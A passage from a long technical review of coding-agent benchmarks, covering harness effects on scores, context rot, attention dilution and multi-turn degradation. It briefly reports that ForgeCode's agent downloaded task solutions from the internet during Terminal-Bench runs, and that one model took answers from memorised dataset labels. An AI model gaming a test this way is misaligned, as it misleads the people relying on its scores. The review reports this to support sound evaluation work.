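| 445 | 1.7 points | 3.4 points |

The 7.8-point gap could therefore be due to chance. A true difference has to be larger than the last column suggests before a benchmark can detect it reliably. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points, and that 45 tasks can't give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of any size.

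imec also left out some runs in which Pi got stuck repeating itself until a four-hour limit. That makes the remaining runs easier to compare, but a developer who used Pi would have had to deal with the stuck ones.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, with one attempt at each of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48 percent of the tasks in Goose and 50 percent in each of the others. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38 percent in Goose and 46 percent in each of the others. That eight-point gap is four tasks, and the 95 percent interval for the difference between Goose and OpenCode runs from zero to 18 points in OpenCode's favour. The study also used nearly the same system prompt in all three harnesses, so it leaves out one of the main ways harnesses differ.

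A private test set removes the worry that a model has seen the answers. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) used 80 tasks from unpublished company code and recent programming contests, with two attempts per task. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 percent in Anthropic's agent software and 50.0 percent in deepagents, an open-source harness that works with many models, a difference of −1.25 points (95 percent interval −10.0 to +7.5). GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 percent in OpenAI's Codex and 54.4 percent in deepagents, a difference of +1.25 points (interval −4.4 to +6.9).

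The near-zero average for Opus combined two opposite results. Opus scored 9.0 points lower with Anthropic's harness on the 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points higher with it on the 19 contest tasks. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the pattern. The sample was also deliberately uneven, with 24 of the 80 tasks being ones on which Opus in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in Codex had different results during screening.

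### Token use

Vats and Golev's best-known result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1,147,740 against 28,142, both with Qwen). The Goose figure looks too low. Goose solved 24 of 50 tasks and averaged 18 turns per task, which works out at about 750 tokens per turn. That is hardly enough for a harness that resends its instructions, tool definitions and history every turn. Goose reported only a single total, and Vats and Golev list differences in counting among the possible reasons for the gap.

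Other measurements suggest that most of the factor of 40 comes from differences in how tokens are counted. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran both harnesses with ten models and recorded an average of 331,000 tokens per task for OpenCode and 249,000 for Goose. Arjmandi revised *Harness or Model?* after finding that some vendors' software includes cached tokens in the input total while others' reports them separately. Overlooking this difference had inflated the recorded cost of many deepagents runs by a factor of five to eight.

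Harnesses still differ in cost. Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's token counts at the provider's list price. The most expensive harness cost 3 percent more than the cheapest with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks. The lightest harness isn't always the cheapest. Although mini-SWE-agent has the shortest instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most input tokens in it, averaging 141 steps compared with 104 in Claude Code.

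### Larger gaps across seven harnesses

*Harness-Bench* covers a wider range of work than most of these tests. Yao and colleagues ran ten models in seven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Goose, with one attempt at each of 274 tasks. Only 81 of the tasks are in software engineering, and most of the rest are in business operations, systems work or research. Automatic checks gave partial credit for completed parts of a task.

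For nine of the ten models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. This range tends to grow as a study adds harnesses, and a single weak harness can account for much of it. Nanobot, a lightweight general agent, scored lowest with six of the ten models. Without it, the ranges for the three GPT-5.6 models fall from 5.0–6.6 points to 2.6–3.3.

The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen often tried to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models used Goose's shell to read text files instead. Qwen sometimes found the shell too but still failed to produce the required files, so the missing tool explains only part of the 39.2-point gap.

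Models with higher average scores generally varied less between harnesses, but this pattern disappeared when Yao and colleagues counted only tasks completed in full. GLM-5.3 earned full credit on 35.8 percent of tasks in OpenCode and 22.3 percent in Codex, although its average scores, which include partial credit, differed by less than two points. Changing the harness can therefore have a larger effect when only fully completed tasks count.

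### The 22-point spread on Terminal-Bench

Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. The scores range from 58.0 percent (± 2.9) in Claude Code to 79.8 percent (± 1.6) in ForgeCode, another coding agent, and chance can't plausibly explain that 22-point gap. With Terminus 2, the simple harness that the Terminal-Bench team maintains as a baseline, the model scored 62.9 percent (± 2.7).

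A leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, though, because a company can adjust its harness to the public tasks until the score rises, and it can choose which results to submit. Without a separate set of unseen tasks, nobody can tell how much of the gain would carry over to other work.

Some entries also benefited from access to answers. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing an AGENTS.md file, and that in several cases it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The Terminal-Bench team set the scores for those attempts to zero. ForgeCode's 79.8 percent is too high if it predates that correction. But another harness, Capy, scored 75.3 percent, 17 points above Claude Code, so the downloads can't account for the whole spread.

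The low end of the range has problems too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found faults in 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, such as tests that rejected valid solutions, and released a repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores rose for most of the 19 agents they retested, and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than the general trend predicted. They also cite earlier repairs by the company Z.ai, which found that a missing system utility made Claude Code crash. Repairing the task environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4 to 57.9 percent. Some of Claude Code's deficit on the original leaderboard therefore probably came from the test setup.

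For version 2.1, members of the Terminal-Bench team ran the evaluations themselves. Six models have results in both their developer's harness and Terminus 2:

| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 (Codex) | 78.2 | +5.2 |
| Claude 5 Fable | 83.1 (Claude Code) | 80.4 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 (Claude Code) | 74.6 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7 (Claude Code) | 66.1 | +3.6 |
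| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7 (Gemini CLI) | 70.3 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 (Gemini CLI) | 74.4 | −8.1 |

Each score has a margin of error of 2.0 to 2.9 points, so most of these differences are individually uncertain. All three Claude models did slightly better in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, but on the original benchmark Opus 4.6 had done slightly worse in Claude Code.

### Time limits

Terminal-Bench stops an agent when a task's time runs out, so a slow harness fails some tasks it might have finished. At the standard limits, Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. When they allowed up to 32 times as much time, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini, so Codex's advantage with these models was mostly speed.

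More than half of all failed attempts on the repaired benchmark ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18 percent in Gemini CLI to 68 percent in Claude Code, but the harnesses ran different models. Buchanan and colleagues set the GPT models to their highest reasoning level, which probably made the time limits matter more.

Whether to count such a gap depends on what the reader wants to know. A developer waiting for a repair cares about speed, so an agent that takes four times as long is worse for that purpose. A researcher asking whether a model can do the task at all would want the longer time limit.

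Scores also depend on how a benchmark grades unfinished runs. In Arjmandi's study, 81 attempts reached the 20-minute limit, and 22 of them had already produced code that passed the tests. Arjmandi counted these as solved. Counting every timeout as a failure would have given the same runs lower scores. In Liu and Han's first round of runs, very few attempts failed because time ran out, which may help explain why their harnesses scored so close together.

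### Poor connections between model and harness

*TestEvo-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to write tests for changed code, has one of the clearest examples of a gap caused by incompatibility. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 77.5 percent of tasks in Claude Code and 66.1 percent in SWE-Agent, an academic harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.5 percent in Gemini CLI and 68.6 percent in SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent itself failed on 14.1 percent of tasks with Claude and 10.1 percent with Gemini, enough to account for both gaps.

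The adapter, the software that links a harness to a benchmark, can matter even more. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness solved 19.1 percent of tasks with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a complete one. They also cite evidence that models trained on records from one harness can lose as much as 29 points when run in another. A model may therefore score low in an unfamiliar harness because it was trained on a different one.

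The harness can also matter more when context space is limited. In Lewis's *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), shortening old tool results in a very small context window raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. In Liu and Han's study, Qwen3.8-27B's history outgrew the context window in 11 of 45 attempts with mini-SWE-agent, which has no compaction. The other two harnesses compacted their histories and lost at most one attempt this way, but they still failed most of the tasks where mini-SWE-agent had run out of context.

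### Do production harnesses score higher than minimal ones?

On single repair tasks, the best evidence shows no consistent advantage for either benchmark harnesses or real coding agents. A model's mini-SWE-agent score is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many such tasks it would solve in Claude Code, give or take about five points. OpenCode's results with Qwen and DeepSeek show that some pairings of harness and model fall outside that range. On Terminal-Bench, model developers' own products usually score somewhat higher than Terminus 2, at least under the standard time limits.

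A November 2026 comparison ran newer models on *EverydayBench* (2026), a set of 77 everyday digital tasks, such as looking up and comparing information. Most involve no coding. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 25 of the tasks in Codex, 17 in Goose, 16 in Pi and 10 in Qwen Code. GPT-6 Sol completed 30 in Codex and 25 in Qwen Code. Chance could easily explain the five-task gap with Sol, but not the 15-task gap with Luna. Pi beat Qwen Code but trailed Codex, which also shows how much production harnesses differ among themselves.

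Success on single tasks may also be a poor guide to longer work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 coding requests. Each request started a new conversation but built on the code the agent had left behind. On average, the agents completed 95 percent of requests given one at a time but only 51 percent of chains. The share of chains completed ranged from 39.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Cuadron and Gupta used mini-SWE-agent as the harness, so these results can't show whether a production harness would do better or worse.

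A harness difference of 1.5 points on single tasks is too small for most of these studies to detect, but it could become a 14-point difference over a chain of 20 requests. If an agent handles each request correctly 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets through all 20 without an error 54 percent of the time. At 95.5 percent per request, that falls to 40 percent.

### Does a score belong to the model or to the pair?

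Gorinova and colleagues at Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, argue that a benchmark score describes the whole system, not just the model. They want submissions to state the versions of the model, harness, environment and dataset, and to include at least one extra run in which something other than the model changes.

Changing the harness affects some models' scores more than others, so a ranking from one harness may not hold in another. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by about four points in Terminus 2 and lost by about four in Gemini CLI. Liu and Han's results for the 45 hard tasks also show a reversal, though both comparisons use small samples. In two runs with mini-SWE-agent, HY4-Preview solved 26 and 24 tasks, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 21 and 20. In OpenCode, DeepSeek solved 27 in both runs, while HY4-Preview solved 21 and 24.

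Gorinova and colleagues argue that changing the harness can move a score as much as a new generation of models. Their main evidence is the Terminal-Bench spread, which has problems of selection and setup. In more controlled comparisons, the model usually matters more. Liu and Han found that changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the harness. They also cite another benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness.

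Large differences between models are therefore likely to hold across harnesses. In each of the three harnesses Liu and Han tried, Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 36 of the 45 hard tasks. No other model they ran in all three solved more than 27 in any of them. When two models are a few points apart, their ranking applies only to the harness that produced it, and a rerun in the same harness might reverse it.

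## Does a longer context make a model worse when the task stays the same?

In Liu and Han's comparison, Claude Code sent about 16,000 more tokens than mini-SWE-agent at every step, and average success barely changed. A long session can add many times that amount. To measure the effect of extra text alone, researchers take a question that a model can answer from a short input. They add other text without changing the question or the information it depends on, and measure how far accuracy falls.

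Many long-context tests don't isolate length in this way. In Graphwalks, a test from OpenAI, the model searches outwards from a random starting point in a network of linked codes. A longer input means a larger network, which is harder to search. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) makes this objection and keeps the difficulty constant in most of its own experiments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using the same tasks at every length and running each several times.

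### Where the information is and how it is worded

The best-known long-context test is Needle in a Haystack, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. The model must answer a question about one sentence (the needle) hidden in a long stretch of unrelated essays (the haystack). Newer models score almost perfectly, but the question usually shares words with the needle, which makes the needle easy to find.

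Also in 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues published *Lost in the Middle*. According to Bryson (2026) in *Make It Show Its Work First*, they found that models were often most accurate when the necessary information came at the beginning or end of a long input, and less accurate when it was in the middle.

NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, removed the words that the question shared with the sentence answering it. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the only relevant information in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Scores fell significantly as the input grew. Chroma points out that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge of this kind, so the test measures knowledge as well as retrieval.

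The position effect has faded in newer models. Chroma placed needles at 11 depths and found no notable difference between them. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 well-known claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It lists trouble with facts in the middle of long contexts as "expired", meaning the fitted effect is now a fifth of its original size or less. Individual models can still show the position effect. *Lost in the Evidence?* (Parapar, 2026) found that testing with a small set of questions can hide or exaggerate the effect of document order.

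### Chroma's context rot study

Chroma, which makes a search database for AI applications, tested 18 models in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models. It called the decline in performance with longer contexts "context rot", a term that has since become common among developers.

The main experiments extended Needle in a Haystack. Chroma's researchers wrote eight needles for each of two topics and checked that nothing else in the haystack answered the question. They then tested eight input lengths, up to each model's maximum. Accuracy fell with length in every experiment, and faster when the needle's wording was less similar to the question's. The stronger models did well on the less similar pairs when the input was short, so the pairs alone weren't too difficult.

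Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The correct answer was to write every week, while a distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. When they failed, the GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer.

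The filler affected performance even when it was irrelevant. All 18 models did better, on average, when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences than when it left the essays in their original order. Chroma has no firm explanation for this, but it shows that a result for one kind of filler may not apply to another of the same length.

A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, while shortened versions containing only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did better on the short versions. Reasoning before answering helped at both lengths but didn't close the gap. The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer when uncertain. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the conversation gave no dates for two events, although it included both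 dates. The full histories also contained distractors, so this experiment measures the combined effect of length and having to find the right passage.

In the simplest task, models had to copy a list of up to 10,000 words that were identical except for one. Copying became less accurate as the list grew, and some models started to produce unrelated text. The output also grew with the list, which gave models more chances to make a mistake.

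### When the model can recite everything it needs

A model might fail on a long input only because it doesn't find the relevant passage. To test this explanation, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put filler between the evidence and the question in short problems. They also asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of context, Llama could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2 percent lower than with the short versions.

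The recitation test doesn't completely rule out retrieval failure, because reciting and solving took place in separate runs. A model that can copy a problem when asked might still overlook part of it while solving it.

Du and colleagues then made the filler less and less distracting. They replaced the essays with spaces, and accuracy still dropped. When they moved the evidence next to the question, after all the spaces, accuracy dropped by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral. Finally, they masked the filler so the model could not read it. The only remaining difference from the short version was that the positions of the evidence and the question were further apart.

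The table shows the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. Masking requires access to a model's internals, so the three commercial models have results only for spaces.

| Model | Filler | Solved with no filler | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Masked | 57.3% | 35.3% | 40.8% | 7.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Masked | 34.8% | 26.3% | 24.4% | 26.9% |
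| GPT-4o | Spaces | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5 or 3.7) | Spaces | 90.2% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 | Spaces | 86.0% | 75.0% | 83.5% | 84.2% |

The commercial models lost much less than Llama. GPT-4o solved five fewer problems at 30,000 tokens. Gemini lost 11 points at 7,500 tokens but had recovered most of them at 30,000, which doesn't look like a steady effect of length. Llama's result should also be read cautiously, because it lost only 19.4 points on the same problems when the filler was 30,000 spaces. Masked filler should be less distracting than spaces, so part of the larger drop with masking may come from how unusual a masked input is.

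### Attention dilution

One proposed explanation for context rot is that relevant tokens have to compete with more and more irrelevant ones. Language models process text in layers, and most of these layers use attention, a calculation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. The layer gives every token *i* a score *s*ᵢ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

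*w*ᵢ = *e*^(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*s*ⱼ).

Suppose that one relevant token scores *d* higher than each of *N* other tokens, and that those others all have the same score. The common score then cancels out, and the weight of the relevant token is

*w* = *e*^*d* / (*e*^*d* + *N*).

With *d* = 8, *e*^*d* is about 2,981, and the weight shrinks quickly as the context grows.

| Other tokens (*N*) | Weight if *d* = 8 | Weight if *d* = 12 |
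|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.14 |

A modest increase in *d* offsets the drop in the second column. To hold the weight at 0.75, *d* has to equal ln(3*N*), so a context 100 times as long needs a *d* only about 4.6 higher.

Real models are more complicated than this, with many layers that each run several attention calculations in parallel. Most filler scores far below the relevant token in some of these calculations and close to it in others. Even with a weight of 0.03, a relevant token can still determine the result if the contributions from irrelevant tokens are small or cancel out when the layer adds them all up.

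Developers also train and design models to counter dilution. Training on long inputs can make a model produce larger score gaps. YaRN, the method Chroma used to extend Qwen models from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens, scales up the attention scores, which widens the gaps directly. Other models limit *N*. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes several current designs. In Gemma 4 31B, some layers read only the most recent 1,024 tokens, so with *d* = 8 a relevant token inside that window keeps a weight of at least 0.74 however long the conversation becomes. Three-quarters of the layers in Qwen 3.6 27B use a form of linear attention, which carries a fixed-size running state forward instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Both models keep full attention in some layers because a layer with a short window can't reach distant text directly. Dilution can still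 occur in the full-attention layers.

In the same formula, a distractor token with an advantage of 7 instead of 8 takes as much weight as about 1,100 ordinary tokens. Four such distractors among 1,000 ordinary tokens would cut the relevant token's weight from 0.75 to 0.36, but among 100,000 they would cut it only from 0.029 to 0.028. By this formula, distractors should matter less in long inputs, but Chroma found that they did more damage there.

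Du and colleagues' masking experiment is also hard to explain by dilution alone. Masked tokens receive no weight, so *N* doesn't increase and the formula predicts no loss. Du and colleagues suggest that the models learned a positional bias during training. If related pieces of text were mostly close together in the training examples, a large distance between them may cause errors even when everything in between is masked.

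### Advertised and effective context length

A model's advertised context length is the size of its context window, which is 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mai and Attia (2025) observe in *HELM Long Context* that support for long inputs doesn't guarantee that a model can use them well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines effective context length as the largest context at which a model still meets a chosen standard of reliability on a given kind of task. Effective length therefore depends on the task and the standard. A model might reliably find one fact in 128,000 tokens but need a much shorter context for a code change that depends on how several files fit together.

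Scores on MRCR v2, a retrieval test from OpenAI, show how quickly the gap between the two lengths has narrowed. The model reads a long conversation in which the user makes several very similar requests, and it has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. The scores below are for the version with eight such requests. They come from *Long Context Benchmarks*, a comparison from March 2026, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model later in the year.

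| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not given | 24.5% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.4 | Not given | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | 76% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

On this kind of retrieval, context rot has almost disappeared from the best models. In the longest range, OpenAI's models improved from 36.6 to 96.3 percent within 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol averages at least 90 percent up to about half its window, and GPT-6 Astra does so in both ranges.

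Results on Graphwalks have improved less. According to Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on the search task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Part of the decline occurs because the network grows with the input, which makes the problem harder.

High scores can also come from memory. In tests for *LCM* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had to count questions of a certain type in a 131,000-token context. It recognised the public dataset they came from and took the count from its known labels. The published comparison excludes such cases, but a long-context test built from public text may contain similar cases that nobody noticed.

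### Code tasks

The controlled evidence on code comes mostly from older or smaller models than GPT-6 Astra. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B solved 87 percent of 1,055 programming problems when they were given alone and 85 percent when the prompt also contained a long stretch of other text, within a limit of 32,000 input tokens. The two-point difference could partly be chance, but there was a much clearer change in the model's reasoning before the answer, which became 24 percent shorter, falling from an average of 22,837 tokens to 17,429. Extra context can apparently make a model reason less about a problem without much effect on its score, at least when it can usually solve the problems. Shorter reasoning might lower the score more on harder problems.

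Larger declines appear in tests of code comprehension. On LongCodeU, a 2025 benchmark with eight tasks, performance fell substantially beyond 32,000 tokens across nine models with advertised context windows of 128,000 to 1 million tokens. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) inserted relevant and misleading pieces of code at different points in the context, and the models often answered wrongly even though the correct code was there. In *FronTalk* (2026), which simulates conversations about building web pages, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro maintained their performance fairly well past 100,000 tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4's declined sharply.

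More code in the context can also help. *RepoReasoner* (2026) asked models to predict a program's output, given either 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of code selected from the project by a search tool. With the longer selection, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 36.0 to 40.3 percent, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a version trained for code, fell from 40.4 to 37.8. The longer selection was more likely to include the code the model needed, so the comparison changed the available information as well as the length. A coding agent faces the same trade-off when it decides whether to open another file, which may contain code it needs but also lengthens the context.

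For full coding tasks, the evidence from newer models is indirect. Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on benchmarks that included SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, compacting the context frequently to keep it short. They report little or no loss of accuracy compared with keeping the full history. If long histories seriously reduced accuracy on these tasks, shortening them should have improved it substantially. But the summaries may also have left out useful details, which could have offset any gain from the shorter context.

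### When the added text is the agent's own work

Experiments on context length add essays, spaces or unrelated code because such filler leaves the task unchanged. But most of what a coding agent adds to its context is about the task, and much of it is useful. A record of a failed repair can stop the agent from trying the same repair again, so removing that record would change the task as well as the length. Experiments with irrelevant filler may therefore overstate the harm done by a long agent history.

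It may also understate the harm, because some of an agent's own text closely resembles a distractor. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien et al., 2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4's work on a set of repair tasks and found that 834 of its 3,207 file reads, or 26 percent, were of files it had already read. Any copy read before an edit stays in the history, as the faulty version of auth.ts did in the earlier example. *CORVUS* also describes agents that tried to replace text that no longer existed because they were working from an old copy. An outdated version of a function resembles the current one more closely than a professor's writing advice resembles a classmate's. Neither MRCR nor Chroma's experiments include information that was correct when the model read it but became wrong because of the model's own actions.

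Records of agent runs can't easily fill this gap. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on tasks that required increasingly long sets of interdependent repairs. Between the shallowest and deepest tasks, the median prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens, and the average score fell from 83.4 to 23.1 percent. Context length alone explains the drop poorly. Most of the growth in context occurred by the middle of the depth range, but scores kept falling after that, and deeper tasks had lower scores even among runs with similar context lengths.

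That comparison shows that the depth of the task matters, but it can't measure how much harm length does, because the agent's progress partly determines how long its context becomes. An agent that finds the right repair quickly stops early, while one that is stuck keeps reading files and running tests. Long contexts would therefore be more common among failed runs even if length did no harm.

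## Do more turns and steps hurt beyond the length they add?

A model is less likely to complete a task when the user gives the details over several messages instead of all at once, even if the conversation is short. The drop is large in chat tests and less consistent in coding tests. It is harder to judge whether extra steps hurt an agent working alone, because the agent can correct itself using test results and error messages that a chat model doesn't have.

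### One task spread over several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces called shards. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Its first shard asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The others add that his opponent is his sister and give his hourly rate, his target and the melting rate. The correct answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving a net gain of 12. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate will probably give three hours as its answer, and that answer stays in its context.

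A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. At each turn it picks the piece that best fits the conversation, rewords it slightly and reveals nothing else. The tested model gets no warning that details are missing. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user has no pieces left.

The instructions cover Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school mathematics, table captions and document summaries. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each format. Scores were on average 39 percent lower in conversation than with the original instruction, and every model did worse on every task. The 39 percent is relative, so a model that scored 90 with the full instruction would score about 55 in conversation.

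Several checks support the result. When the models received all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message, their scores were 95.1 percent of those with the original wording, so the rewording explains little of the drop. In a sample of conversations the researchers read, mistakes by the simulated user or the grading software hurt the model in less than 2 percent of cases. In the 2026 conference version, Laban and colleagues add that every task fits within 20,000 tokens, and most within 8,000, so very long contexts can't be the cause. The scoring even favours the conversations, because the model can attempt an answer at every turn and its best attempt counts.

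These are the results for Python functions, for six of the models:

| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

Across all 15 models, the average drop on Python is 29 percent, somewhat less than the overall figure. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had no clear advantage.

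### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can fall because a model can no longer solve certain tasks at all, or because it solves the same tasks less consistently. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues calculated two measures from the set *S* of scores on repeated runs of one instruction, then averaged each over all instructions:

aptitude *A* = 90th percentile of *S*

unreliability *U* = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*.

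Suppose a model always solves nine of ten instructions and never solves the tenth. Its average is 90 percent, with *A* = 90 and *U* = 0. If it then always solves six and never solves the other four, its average and *A* both fall to 60, and *U* stays at 0. If it instead solves each of the original nine in only six or seven runs out of ten, its average also falls to 60 percent, but *A* stays at 90 and *U* rises to 90.

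The results were closer to the last case. Aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent, from about 24 points to 50. For GPT-4.1, aptitude fell from 82 to 71 and unreliability rose from 14 to 47. The models could still do most of the tasks, but their results on the same instruction could vary widely from run to run.

The 112 percent figure is easy to overinterpret because *U* is a coarse measure for the four of the six tasks that are pass or fail. On those tasks, an instruction that a model solves in seven runs out of ten gets the maximum unreliability of 100, and so does one that it solves in three. Any change from near-certain to uncertain success will therefore produce a large rise in *U*.

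Reducing randomness in the model's output didn't make it reliable in conversation. Developers can lower a setting called temperature so that the model nearly always picks its most likely next token. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points to 2.8 with the full instruction, but stayed at around 30 in conversation. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

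### Why a complete reminder doesn't fix it

Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed the missing details and gave a full answer too early. They built later answers on the faulty one, which made those answers longer and more cluttered. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and their long replies introduced assumptions the user had never stated.

In one variant of the experiment, the user ended each failed conversation with a message that restated every piece of the instruction and told the model its earlier answers were wrong. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 59.1 to 76.6 percent, which means it corrected about 43 percent of the failures. When GPT-4o got the same list in a new conversation, it succeeded 90.9 percent of the time. Starting again would have corrected at least 78 percent of the failures, even if every failure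 in the new conversations was on an instruction that had failed before. Most of the difference probably comes from the earlier conversation, since the last message the model received contained all the information in both cases.

Models become less reliable as soon as an instruction is split across two messages. In a follow-up experiment with 31 complex instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points when it received each instruction whole, 49 when the instruction was split into two pieces and 71 with eight. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there is more than one. GPT-4o's rise from 49 to 71 suggests that it still matters somewhat, although GPT-4o-mini's unreliability stopped rising after three pieces.

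Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when given two sentences at a time as when given the whole text. New sentences don't change the correct translation of earlier ones, whereas a new requirement can make an existing program wrong. Spreading a coding session over many turns may therefore do much less harm when the turns are separate small jobs than when the user gradually explains a single feature.

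### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same benchmark, two of them from 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, 13.7 points, followed by Grok 4.5 with 16.4, GPT-4o with 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 with 21.1 and Qwen3-14B with 22.4. These are percentage points rather than relative losses, and the paper scored only the final answer, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the original 39 percent. Grok 4.5 scored highest with the full instruction but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna.

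*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same kind of drop in question answering, with and without a search tool. Search adds another problem, because splitting a question over several messages changes the search results.

### Code that changes over several turns

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) turned 792 programming tasks into 2,376 three-turn conversations, three per task. In the expansion version, the user asks for a simple program and then adds features. In the editing version, the user changes an earlier request. For example, the user first asks for a function that runs one fixed system command, then later asks for it to run any command it is given. In the refactoring version, the user asks for the code and then asks for it to be reorganised. The final code must pass the same correctness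 and security tests as in the single-message version.

The table gives the percentage of programs that were both correct and secure.

| Model | One message | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
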